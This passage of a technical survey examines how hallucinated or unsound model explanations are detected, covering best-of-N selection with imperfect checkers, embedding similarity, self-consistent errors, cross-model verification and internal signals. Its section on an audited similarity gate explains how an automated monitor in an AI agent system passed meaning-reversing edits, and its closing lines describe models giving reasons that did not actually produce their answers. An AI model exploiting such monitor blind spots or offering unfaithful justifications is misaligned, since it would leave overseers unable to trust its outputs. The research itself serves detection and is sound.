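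Drawing more samples can make the choice worse if the scorer gives some wrong explanations very high scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this effect by comparing the highest-scoring right and wrong responses. For example, suppose that sound explanations have source similarities averaging 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that unsound ones average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.08. Given one of each, the sound one scores higher about 72% of the time. But only 0.04% of the sound explanations score above 0.90, compared with 3% of the unsound ones, so the highest-scoring explanation in a large sample will almost certainly be unsound. Explanations that copy the source's words but change their meaning, like E2, could produce this pattern.

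*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how much a bad checker worsens results on 512 school mathematics problems, with 32 sampled responses to each. A response picked at random was right 20.9% of the time.

| How the system chose a response | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
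| Checker that looked only at format | 21.3% |

Format was weakly related to correctness, but selecting by format was no better than choosing at random. These results are for answers, and the checkers' errors on explanations could follow a different pattern. Still, the results suggest that an engineer should measure a checker's error rate before letting it override a majority vote.

### When no explanation is sound

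Even the perfect checker failed on 22.8% of the problems, because none of the 32 responses was correct. Selection can affect soundness only when the samples include both sound and unsound explanations. For this reason, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares selection methods only on questions with both right and wrong samples. On Countdown, a set of arithmetic puzzles, the selection error was 24.7% with a majority vote and 3.1% with the paper's checker. These figures don't show how often users would get a right answer, because they leave out the puzzles on which every sample was wrong.

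A system can also decline to choose an explanation unless the source supports every claim in it, or unless it leads the others by a minimum margin. In the battery example, requiring a lead of 0.02 in source similarity would have stopped the system from choosing E2, which led by only 0.01.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses how an imperfect checker limits this approach. Let p be the chance that a sample is sound, τ the chance that the checker accepts a sound sample, and f the chance that it accepts an unsound one. If the system picks at random among the accepted samples and declines when there are none, its chance of choosing a sound explanation from N independent samples is

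P = (τp / a) × [1 − (1 − a)^N], where a = τp + f(1 − p).

With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this chance is 27% with one sample, 64% with four and 78% with ten. Drawing more samples never raises it above 79%, because the checker also accepts some unsound explanations.

If the model can't produce a sound explanation at all, p is 0 and the system should always decline. But the more samples it draws, the more likely it is to accept an unsound explanation instead. With f = 0.1, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.9^N, which is 65% for ten samples and 97% for 32. Running the checker several times on each explanation and taking a majority vote may not help, because its errors on the same text are not independent. If most unsound explanations pass the check more than half the time, majority voting accepts even more of them.

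## What embedding similarity detects and what it misses

In the battery example, the explanation that wrongly put the relay first scored as most similar to the log. Those scores were illustrative, but real encoders make the same kind of mistake because of how developers train them. Understanding this training helps predict which errors a similarity score will detect.

### Why encoders register topic more strongly than truth

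Most text encoders learn by *contrastive training*. Developers collect pairs of related texts, such as questions and their answers, and adjust the encoder until each text is closer to its partner than to the other texts in the same batch. For a text a with partner p, a common form of the loss is

loss = −log [exp(cos(a, p) / τ) / Σ exp(cos(a, d) / τ)].

The sum covers the partner and every other text d in the batch, and τ is a small constant such as 0.05.

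The other texts are usually about something else, so the encoder can find the partner by topic alone. If a has a cosine of 0.80 with its partner and 0.20 with the only other text, the loss is about 0.000006, so this example barely changes the encoder. If the other text were a copy of the partner with one fact changed and a cosine of 0.79, the loss would be 0.60. But few ordinary training pairs come with such a copy, so training does little to teach the encoder the difference.

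*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) argues that texts with the same vocabulary, topic and sentence structure therefore end up close together in embedding space, whether or not they are true. Marín calls this a working hypothesis because nobody has proved it for every encoder trained this way.

*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) reports results that fit this account. Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh took translations with deliberate errors and measured how much each kind of error lowered a translation's similarity to a reference. The table shows how sensitive all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used encoder, was to these errors before and after they trained it on negated sentences.

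| Change to the translation | Standard encoder | After negation training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence instead | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Words shuffled | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Sentence negated | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The standard encoder responded strongly to a change of subject and hardly at all to a wrong number. The shuffling result suggests that it would also respond weakly to swapped roles or causes. "The cell overheated because the fan stopped" and "The fan stopped because the cell overheated" contain the same words, and their order differs less than it would after a full shuffle.

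A faithful paraphrase can get a low similarity score because it shares few words with the original. Take the instruction "The controller must open the relay when a cell overheats". Adding "not" after "must" reverses the meaning but leaves a Jaccard index of 9/10 = 0.90 between the two sets of words. "Too much heat means disconnecting the battery" keeps roughly the same meaning but shares only the word "the", so its index is 1/15 = 0.07. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) describes test sentences for which the index averaged about 0.72 for natural reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. A score that follows wording will tend to rank the reversal above the restatement.

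### Errors that similarity catches

Embedding similarity detects hallucinations well when they change the subject or the style. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite pairs of neighbouring sentences from US federal regulations, either keeping their meaning or changing it significantly. The cosine similarity between each rewritten pair and the nearest passage in the regulations separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.919. After the method set aside half of the pairs as uncertain, it wrongly flagged only 6 of 10,606 faithful pairs but missed 1,185 of 4,751 altered ones.

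Some of the alterations were easy to spot, such as one that turned the circumstances in which an intermediary may charge a fee into "mysterious, almost mythical" ones. In a more realistic test, a smaller model answered questions about the regulations from memory, and the similarity score identified its unsupported or contradicted answers with an F1 of about 0.86. But 86% of the answers were unsupported or contradicted, so flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.93. Kersting and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied between collections of texts.

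Marín collected errors made by a person instead of a model. A non-expert answered 212 questions from memory, inventing an answer when necessary, and Marín paired each answer with a correct one of similar length. A pair counted as detected if the correct answer was closer to the question than the invented one, so guessing would detect 50% of the pairs. Four encoders detected between 69% and 78%.

The rate depended heavily on the kind of error. It was 87.8% for questions about how the world works, where the non-expert often borrowed vocabulary from a neighbouring subject. For example, the invented account of how CRISPR edits genes described correcting protein folding. The rate was only 56.9% in technical subjects with a standard form of answer. The invented account of the database command GROUP BY described splitting a query across machines, but was laid out like any other description of a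 command. These figures come from one person's guesses, so another person's errors might be easier or harder to detect.

Marín also tested a score that subtracts the question's embedding from the answer's and compares the direction of the result with the average for question–answer pairs known to be sound. On 900 claims that specialists had checked, this score had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with 0.45 for an entailment model. On sentences from GPT-3's biographies, the entailment model did better by 0.13. Marín suggests that the biographies contain more small factual substitutions, which barely change the direction.

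An earlier detector used distances between embeddings. Ricco, Cima and Di Pietro (2025), in *Hallucination Detection*, asked two models 64 questions about events between September 2022 and September 2023. Llama 2's training data ended before these events, so they labelled all its answers as hallucinations. Llama 3's data covered the period, so they labelled all its answers as genuine. They embedded keywords from each answer and used a family of distances,

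d(x, y) = (Σ |x_i − y_i|^p)^(1/p),

where p = 2 gives ordinary straight-line distance. To classify a new answer, the detector measured its distances to earlier answers from both models and chose the label whose usual distances they fitted better.

The best accuracy was 66%, with one keyword per answer and p = 0.5. The other settings in the main results table scored between 47% and 63%, so the best figure is probably partly due to luck. The labels are a bigger problem, because the detector could have scored 66% by recognising which model wrote an answer, without detecting whether the answer was true. Ricco and colleagues acknowledge that some of Llama 3's answers may have been hallucinations.

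Frias found more direct evidence that embeddings contain some information about meaning. When reversals and paraphrases had the same high word overlap with the original, the two strongest of nine encoder configurations separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Each comparison used only ten reversals and ten paraphrases, and the 95% confidence interval for the 0.90 result ran from 0.73 to 1.00.

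This seems to conflict with Marín's view that the angles between embeddings can't separate a true answer from a false one with similar wording, but the two tests compared different things. Marín compared answers with a question. On the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA, cosine similarity had an AUROC of only 0.365, because the false answers were usually closer to the question than the true ones. A question like "What is the capital of Australia?" doesn't show whether "Sydney" or "Canberra" is right. Frias compared each edited sentence with an original that contained the correct instruction. An encoder is more likely to expose an error when one of the two texts contains the truth.

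### Testing the "semantic illusion"

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, December 2025) tests a check that averages three scores for each response: its cosine distance from the closest sentence in the source, an entailment model's estimate of how likely it is that the source does not imply the response, and the share of the response's content words that have little overlap with the source. Sinha set thresholds to catch about 95% of hallucinations and measured the *false positive rate*, the share of sound responses that the check flags.

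| Dataset | Origin of the hallucinations | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Sinha swapped in answers from other documents | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote wrong answers on request | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models made errors in ordinary tasks | 88% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 made errors in biographies | 50% |

Sinha concludes that embeddings can't distinguish plausible hallucinations from accurate text, and calls this failure the semantic illusion. The proposed cause is training on human preferences, which rewards models for sounding convincing and so makes their errors harder to detect.

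HaluEval is weak evidence that preference training causes such errors. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), who built the dataset, produced most of its errors on purpose, though Sinha presents them as real hallucinations. They gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and background facts, asked it in two different ways for a plausible but wrong answer, and had it pick the more plausible result. In one example, "U.S. Highway 60" became "U.S. Highway 70". HaluEval also contains 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses that people checked for errors, but these lack the source documents that Sinha's check needs. The 100% result therefore applies to deliberately written near-misses and doesn't show how often preference training produces such errors.

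RAGTruth is better evidence because its errors arose in normal use. The 88% figure is based on 65 sound responses, with a confidence interval from 77% to 95%, so the check clearly flagged most of them. The WikiBio figure is much less certain because about 92% of the 238 texts contain hallucinations, which leaves about 19 sound ones, and the test used only some of these. Sinha also treats the WikiBio scores as reversed compared with HaluEval's, but in the paper's own figures, hallucinated texts have the higher average score in both datasets.

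The claim that sound and hallucinated responses overlap completely on HaluEval is also too strong. Sinha does not define a measure of overlap. If the two sets of scores had the same distribution, the AUROC would be 0.5, but it was 0.72 for the embedding score alone and 0.81 for the average of all three.

A score can separate most cases and still produce many false alarms at a 95% catch rate, because the threshold depends on the hallucinations that look most like sound text. If both sets of scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, the false positive rate at this catch rate would be 79% for an AUROC of 0.72 and 29% for an AUROC of 0.94. The actual rate was 100%, which means the hardest few per cent of hallucinations scored as safer than every sound response.

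The entailment model had the same difficulty, so the problem is not specific to embeddings. Its average entailment probability was 0.93 for sound responses and 0.41 for hallucinated ones, but some hallucinations scored nearly 1. Catching 95% of hallucinations required flagging every response that scored below about 0.999, which included virtually all the sound ones.

Other choices in a test can matter as much as the dataset. Marín reports an AUROC of 0.941 for cosine similarity on 10,000 question-answering examples from HaluEval, but compared each answer with the question instead of the source. Differences in answer length may also have raised the score. The instructions let ChatGPT make a wrong answer about five words longer than the right one, which is a large difference when the right answer is a single word, such as "Conservative".

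Sinha also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as a judge on 200 HaluEval responses. Its false positive rate was 7%, which Sinha contrasts with 100% for embeddings. The comparison is uneven because the embedding check was set to catch about 95% of the hallucinations, while the judge answered only "faithful" or "hallucination" and had no threshold to adjust to that target. The judge still did better overall, with an F1 of 0.91 compared with 0.75 for the average of the three scores.

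### When a reversal passes the check

Developers use similarity scores in automatic checks called gates, which act when the cosine between two texts crosses a fixed value. In August 2026, Frias audited a gate from a working system of AI agents. The gate was meant to detect when rewriting an instruction had changed its meaning, and to raise an alarm if the cosine between the original and the rewrite fell below 0.60.

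Frias tested embedding similarity on 56 edits that changed the meaning of the text, and it flagged none of them. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. One edit, which scored 0.96, changed an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness into one to administer it.

Moving the threshold would not have helped much. The cosine similarities for 15 faithful rewrites ranged from 0.869 to 0.993, well inside the range for the harmful edits. Even when Frias chose the threshold on the test data, the best balanced accuracy was 0.573.

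The gate's score did worst on changes that are easy to overlook. In the two sets of edits, its AUROC was 0.000 and 0.125 for edits that weakened "must" to "should", 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities, and 0.433 and 0.442 for negation. Values below 0.5 mean that harmful edits usually scored as closer to the original than faithful rewrites did.

To separate the effects of wording and meaning, Frias wrote four variants of each original sentence:

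| | Much shared wording | Little shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same decision | Light paraphrase | Full restatement |
| Opposite decision | Small edit that reverses it | Reversal in new words |

With ten originals for each of two tasks, this gave 80 pairs. All nine encoder configurations almost perfectly distinguished pairs that shared much of their wording from pairs that shared little, with AUROCs of at least 0.975. When the amount of shared wording was the same, their AUROCs for distinguishing pairs with the same decision from pairs with opposite decisions ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The configuration used in the gate had AUROCs of 0.535 and 0.440 on the two tasks, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

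People tend to write reversals as small edits and faithful versions as full restatements, so a natural test set compares only lightly edited reversals with fully restated faithful versions. This less careful comparison gave Frias a more extreme result, with an AUROC of exactly 0 in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. An early version of the study concluded that reversals move an embedding less than restatements do. After Frias matched the wording, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

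Frias then tested three repairs on both sets of edits. Switching to the encoder that had done best in the audit gave a balanced accuracy of 0.485 on one set and 0.433 on the other. Combining cosine with word overlap scored 0.750 on the first set but only 0.533 on the second. An entailment model's AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533. Frias had the second set written in a separate session, and the relation between wording and meaning was different there. A repair tuned to one writer's habits may therefore fail on another writer's edits.

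Similarity gates can also remove evidence before a check begins. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building applications with language models, has a filter that discards one of two documents as a duplicate when their cosine similarity exceeds 0.95. In Frias's tests, when two documents disagreed, the filter discarded one of them 20% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder. An engineer who removes duplicates from the battery documents this way could lose the only passage that contradicts a false claim.

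The audit is small, with only ten pairs per task in each cell of the two-by-two design. One person labelled the pairs, and a single model generated the texts. Frias also tested only one working system end to end. The failure on all 56 edits is strong evidence against that particular gate, but the AUROCs for individual encoders could change considerably with more data.

### Training an encoder on altered facts

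If encoders miss altered facts because training rarely penalises them for it, adding such cases to the training data should help. The negation training by Anschütz and colleagues did help with negation, but it did almost nothing for changed numbers and made the encoder less sensitive to replaced names.

In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tried the same approach with a wider range of errors. A language model wrote two versions of each of about 83,000 short texts. One kept the facts but changed the style, and was usually much longer. The other kept nearly all the words but changed one fact, name, number, causal direction or order of events. For example, a sentence about the surface of magnesium became one about beryllium. Adeola then trained a small, 80-million-parameter encoder to place each original closer to its faithful rewrite than to its altered copy.

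| On 8,327 test cases | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine, original and faithful rewrite | 0.8269 | 0.9823 |
| Mean cosine, original and altered copy | 0.9919 | 0.9495 |
| Cases where the faithful rewrite was closer | 0.42% | 29.37% |

The averages are now in the right order, but the altered copy is still closer in about 71% of cases. This can happen because large improvements in a minority of cases raise the average. A check that compares individual explanations would still usually rate the altered one higher.

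The starting figure is very low partly because of how the test was designed. Faithful rewrites averaged 574 words, compared with 116 for both the originals and the altered copies, and the untrained encoder penalised longer rewrites more. After training, the length of the rewrite made almost no difference. But the altered copies always matched the original in length and style, so the test doesn't show how the encoder would handle two explanations of equal length. Adeola did not have people check whether the generated rewrites preserved the facts.

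The training also made the encoder worse at judging summaries. Because every faithful rewrite in the training data kept all the facts, the encoder learned to treat missing facts as a difference. Experts judged one football summary fully consistent with its article, but its similarity to the article fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after training. Across 1,600 summaries, the correlation between similarity to the source and expert ratings of consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.02. The training would also lower the similarity between a short explanation and a long source.

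After training, the encoder could still give more weight to names than to the claims made about them. One summary of an article about Liverpool's football team used the right names but made false claims about a player and drugs. Experts rated its consistency 2 out of 5, yet training raised its similarity score from 0.41 to 0.89. Training helped with another summary, which misreported a player's attitude to a transfer, by lowering its score from 0.87 to 0.64. Adeola recommends the encoder for studying how well facts are preserved when style changes, but warns against using it as a general measure of factual accuracy.

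### Which errors change the similarity score

The table below combines results from different tests, so its figures are not directly comparable. Sensitivity is the measure Anschütz and colleagues used, and an unrelated sentence scores 0.98 on it.

| Difference between the texts | Does similarity register it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from another document | Strongly | Sinha caught about 95% with no false alarms |
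| Invented mechanism with vocabulary from a neighbouring subject | Usually | Marín detected 87.8% in subjects where this was common |
| Wrong content in a standard format | Barely | Marín detected 56.9%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Replaced name | Weakly | Anschütz and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.12 |
| Negation or reversal | Weakly in most cases, better in strong encoders with matched wording | Anschütz and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.14, and Frias found AUROCs of 0.79–0.90 for the two strongest configurations |
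| Changed number or quantity | Hardly at all | Anschütz and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.01 for numbers |
| "Must" weakened to "should" | Less than a faithful rewrite | Frias found AUROCs of 0.000 and 0.125 |
| Swapped roles, or cause and effect | Probably weakly | Anschütz and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.20 even for shuffling all the words |
| Common misconception, compared only with the question | In the wrong direction | Marín found an AUROC of 0.365 |
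| Faithful rewrite in a different style, with no error | Often more than a changed fact | Adeola found the altered copy closer in 99.58% of cases before training |

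## When all the explanations repeat the same error

A better similarity measure can help detect when two explanations disagree, but not when all the explanations make the same false claim. Which methods can detect this kind of error depends on its source.

### How persistent errors arise

Many persistent errors come from the training data. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) attribute these to outdated information, flawed sources, biases and myths. They give the example of an exam question about treating a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. When they shuffled the answer options, Llama 3 8B switched between drugs. The instruction-tuned version chose tetracycline every time, although this drug, unlike amoxicillin, has known risks in pregnancy.

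Training data also go out of date. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. Only one model correctly answered a question that depended on a 2024 ruling by the Constitutional Court, probably because the ruling came too late for the others' training data. Taking more samples from those models would not have supplied the missing ruling.

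A model can also be persistently wrong about something it has learned correctly. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, and repeated them in equivalent but less direct prompts. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting hallucinations, depending on the model and the setting, were highly confident, and these changed less from prompt to prompt than other hallucinations did. An error that persists across several rewordings might therefore still disappear when the question is asked more directly.

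The prompt itself can introduce the error. Suppose the engineer rewords the question several times but always asks what caused the overvoltage. The log shows that the voltage stayed within limits, but a model that accepts the premise will explain an overvoltage however the engineer orders the documents. A fixed set of answers can have a similar effect. All 15 models in the Colombian test missed a question about the composition of Congress whose correct answer was, in effect, "none of the above". Manrique and colleagues observe that models tend to pick a concrete, plausible option instead.

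Finally, the source may be wrong, as when the battery's temperature sensor is faulty. Reference answers can also be wrong. One of the hardest questions in the Colombian test had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)", and only one model gave the answer marked as correct. A tester should check the reference answer before treating a shared answer as a persistent error.

### How detectors perform on persistent errors

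Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models in nine sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, and had each model answer every question 16 times. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 answers shared it. On science questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern continues, self-consistent errors will make up a growing share of models' mistakes.

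They then tested several detectors on four models and two datasets. For each combination they built one test set with only inconsistent errors and another with the same number of self-consistent errors, and added correct answers to both. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
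| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict from a model's hidden states whether an answer is correct. The probes in the table were trained on one dataset and tested on the other.

Semantic entropy performs so poorly partly because of how the test errors were selected. Tan and colleagues chose self-consistent errors because all their samples agreed, and semantic entropy counts agreement as a sign of safety. Samples of a correct answer sometimes vary a little, so correct answers can look more suspicious than these errors, which explains the scores below 0.5. The falls in the other rows are more informative because those detectors do not compare samples. Self-consistent errors seem harder to distinguish from correct answers even in the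 hidden states.

### Prompt multiplicity

Ganesh and colleagues tested 16 models on eight benchmarks to measure how often a model's answers change with the prompt. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the solved examples, shuffled the answer options or paraphrased the text. They call the resulting changes in individual answers *prompt multiplicity* and measure it in two ways.

*Ambiguity* describes a whole benchmark. It is the share of questions for which at least two prompts lead to different answers:

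ambiguity = (1/n) Σ d_k

Here n is the number of questions, and d_k is 1 if any two prompts produce different answers to question k and 0 otherwise.

*Self-consistency* describes one question. It is the probability that two randomly chosen prompts, i and j, give the same answer:

SC_k = P(answer to question k under prompt i = answer under prompt j)

Suppose the engineer gives a model a fixed list of causes under ten prompts, and it chooses overvoltage under nine and heat under one. The self-consistency, or the chance that two independently drawn prompts produce the same answer, is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Ganesh and colleagues call a question *prompt-agnostic* if this value is at least 0.8, so overvoltage would count as a prompt-agnostic error, even though the one different answer also raises the benchmark's ambiguity. If the split were eight to two, the value would be 0.68 and the answer would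 count as randomness. They apply this label to both right and wrong answers, since a right answer that depends on the prompt could easily have been wrong.

On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, ambiguity was between 50% and 61% for five of the six models in the main results and 31% for the sixth, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between prompts, so it did not reveal the changes on individual questions. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, ambiguity was 17% to 23%, and most of the errors were prompt-agnostic. A consistency check would therefore have much more inconsistency to detect on the medical questions than on the misconceptions.

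Ganesh and colleagues also examined whether four detection scores, including a version of SelfCheckGPT, track correctness or consistency. For each model, they averaged each score separately over correct and incorrect answers, then tested whether the two averages differed reliably across the 16 models. They did the same for prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers. Four scores and three benchmarks gave 12 comparisons of each kind. The difference was significant (p < 0.05) in 11 of the 12 consistency comparisons but only six of the 12 correctness comparisons. On TruthfulQA, none of the scores reliably separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

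These tests compare averages and don't measure how well a score would classify single answers, so a detector could still be useful where a test found no difference. The models were also fairly old and had at most 30 billion parameters. More importantly for explanations, all the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, where a changed answer is easy to recognise. Two free-form explanations nearly always differ somehow, so a tester would first have to decide which differences matter.

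### Bringing in a second model

Alansari and Luqman describe SAC3, which rewords the question and also compares a model's answers with those of a different model, since the second model may not have learned the same error.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, measured how much a second model adds. They first trained a neural network on the entailment scores between one model's samples, to estimate the best result that any formula could get from them. The best existing formulas came close to this ceiling, so inventing another agreement score for a single model would probably gain little. They then added samples from a second model, the verifier, and combined two distances:

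D = (1 − λ)D_self + λD_cross

D_self is 1 minus the average entailment between the first model's samples, D_cross is 1 minus the average entailment between the two models' samples, and λ is the weight given to the verifier. With Llama 3 70B as the verifier, the AUROC rose by 0.07 to 0.10 on average, depending on the dataset. Even a verifier weaker than the first model could help.

To save computation, Xue and colleagues also propose a two-stage version. It accepts an answer if D_self is very low, rejects it if D_self is very high, and consults the verifier only when D_self falls in between. This version handles persistent errors poorly. Suppose all ten explanations attribute the battery shutdown to an overvoltage, so D_self is 0.05, and the verifier's explanations attribute it to heat, so D_cross is 0.80. With equal weights, D is 0.425, which might raise an alarm. But if the two-stage version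 accepts anything below 0.10, it will accept the overvoltage answer without consulting the verifier. An engineer worried about persistent errors should send at least some of the most consistent explanations to the second model.

Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, present a method called Finch-Zk, which checks text sentence by sentence. It collects samples from several models under varied prompts, and a judge model decides whether each sample supports a sentence (0), contradicts it (1) or leaves it open (0.5). The sentence's score is the weighted average:

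score(b) = Σ w_j s(b, j) / Σ w_j

where s(b, j) is the verdict on sentence b from sample j, and w_j is that sample's weight. If six of ten equally weighted samples come from the model that invented the overvoltage and repeat it, while four from other models contradict it, the score is 0.4. Samples from the first model alone would give 0. The mix of models therefore matters, because samples from the model that made the error pull the score down.

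Goel and colleagues tested Finch-Zk on 847 responses in which people had marked the errors. Its F1 score was 0.651 for whole responses and 0.492 for sentences. When all the samples came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the scores were 0.620 and 0.485, so using other models added little. Having Claude 4 Sonnet judge all of a response's sentences together raised the sentence score further, to 0.561. The test did not separate persistent errors from unstable ones, so the other models may have helped more with persistent errors than with errors overall.

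Tan and colleagues tested a second model specifically on self-consistent errors. Their *cross-model probe* gives the first model's answer to this second model, the verifier, trains a probe on the verifier's hidden states, and combines the result with the first model's own probe. On a new dataset, this raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The verifier reads each answer only once, but the method requires access to its hidden states, and training the probe requires answers already marked right or wrong.

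The choice of verifier affected detection. For Qwen 2.5 7B on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter verifier from the same family raised this to 0.836, while adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised it to 0.845. Adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama raised it to 0.879, and that Llama alone reached 0.874. An engineer could therefore use an open model to check a commercial model whose hidden states are inaccessible.

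### When two models share the error

A second model adds little if it makes the same mistake. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often. In a second set of 349 models, those with the same underlying architecture also agreed more often.

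More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their makers differed. Two leading models from different companies are therefore less independent than they may seem. A weak verifier still isn't preferable, because accurate models make fewer errors. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrates models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer.

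In the Colombian test, models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 74.6% for the average model and 90.5% for the best. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, because the best model did better than the vote. But the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so it helps someone who doesn't know which model is best. The researchers also point out that on 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. This is little evidence of hidden knowledge, since if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

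Different models also make similar errors when they forecast events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds that their errors correlate at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

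Tan and colleagues seem to contradict all this. They report that only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen 2.5 14B led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. The figures have different bases, though. The 60% and 87% count only cases in which both models were wrong, while the 9.6% includes questions that the second model answered correctly. For a check, the useful number is the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats:

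share repeated = P(second model wrong | first wrong) × P(same error | both wrong)

If a second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the two give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, the second repeats 30% of the first's errors. Comparing the models' answers can't expose those errors. Two models may be less likely to make the same error in a free-form explanation, which can be wrong in more ways than an answer to a four-option question, unless both learned the same misconception.

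### Signals inside the model

A model might process a memorised error differently from a well-supported fact even if it outputs both with equal confidence. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, look for such a difference in the model's *gradient*, which shows how to change its weights to make a given answer more likely. They expect small disturbances to affect memorised errors more than facts that appeared in many training contexts.

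Their method takes the model's own answer and picks out the main name in it. It computes the gradient for that name, g, in the model's last layer. It then adds random noise to the embeddings of the question's tokens and computes the gradient again, g′. The score is

S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′)).

A high score means the gradient is large and the noise changes its direction, which the method treats as a sign of hallucination.

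To test this on persistent errors, Liew and colleagues kept only questions on which five samples at temperature 1 largely agreed. Across two Llama models and three datasets, gradient sensitivity had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. Gradient sensitivity beat the next best of the six other methods by about 0.12 on SQuAD, but by less than 0.03 on the other two datasets. Semantic entropy did better here than in the tests by Tan and colleagues, probably because a filter based on only five samples left more variation to detect.

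The theory behind the score is less convincing than the results. It assumes that the gradient is zero before noise is added, but then S would be zero for both facts and errors. In practice, the gradient is usually larger when the model gives its answer a lower probability, so S may partly measure ordinary uncertainty. However, Liew and colleagues compared the score with a direct measure of the curvature of the loss and found a correlation of 0.855.

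The reliance on names is a bigger obstacle for explanations. "The fan stopped before the relay opened" and "The relay opened before the fan stopped" mention the same parts, so focusing on one part would not isolate the order of events. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and it may flag rare but true facts, which a model often has to memorise from few examples.

### Outside evidence

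Evidence from outside the models can expose errors that all of them share, provided that it is independent of whatever caused the error.

| Cause of the error | Could a second model expose it? | Outside evidence that could |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated training data | Yes, if its data are newer | A current document |
| Common misconception | Only if it has not learned the same one | A specialist reference |
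| False premise in every prompt | Only if it challenges the premise | The log, used to check the question itself |
| Faulty source | Rarely, if it reads the same source | A measurement from another sensor |

In the overvoltage example, the engineer could treat the question's premise as a claim, check it against the log they already have, and find that the voltage stayed within limits.

Searching for evidence can make a model's answers less stable. On two benchmarks, Ganesh and colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages retrieved by word matching. More answers became consistently correct, but many of the persistent errors turned into answers that varied with the prompt. Different wordings of a question had retrieved different passages. This partly helps consistency checks, which can detect errors that vary.

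Retrieved evidence does not guarantee better detection either. On the responses that Goel and colleagues used, GPT-4 with retrieved references had an F1 score of 0.569 for whole responses, while Finch-Zk had 0.651 without references. The comparison is uneven because the GPT-4 results date from 2023 and Finch-Zk used newer models.

### When the explanation is about the model's own answer

Agreement can also mislead when a model explains why it gave an answer, because the model can consistently give a reason that didn't produce the answer. In the earlier example, the note "probably heat" alone led the model to answer "overheating". If all ten explanations cite the cell that passed 60 °C, they agree with each other and the log supports them, but none is faithful. The model may give this reason each time simply because it is the most natural justification.

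*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) proposes that an explanation should, at minimum, support the model's answer more than the opposite answer. GPT-4 failed to meet this requirement when it judged whether a hotel review was genuine. When asked to justify each verdict, it cited the review's very positive language both times.

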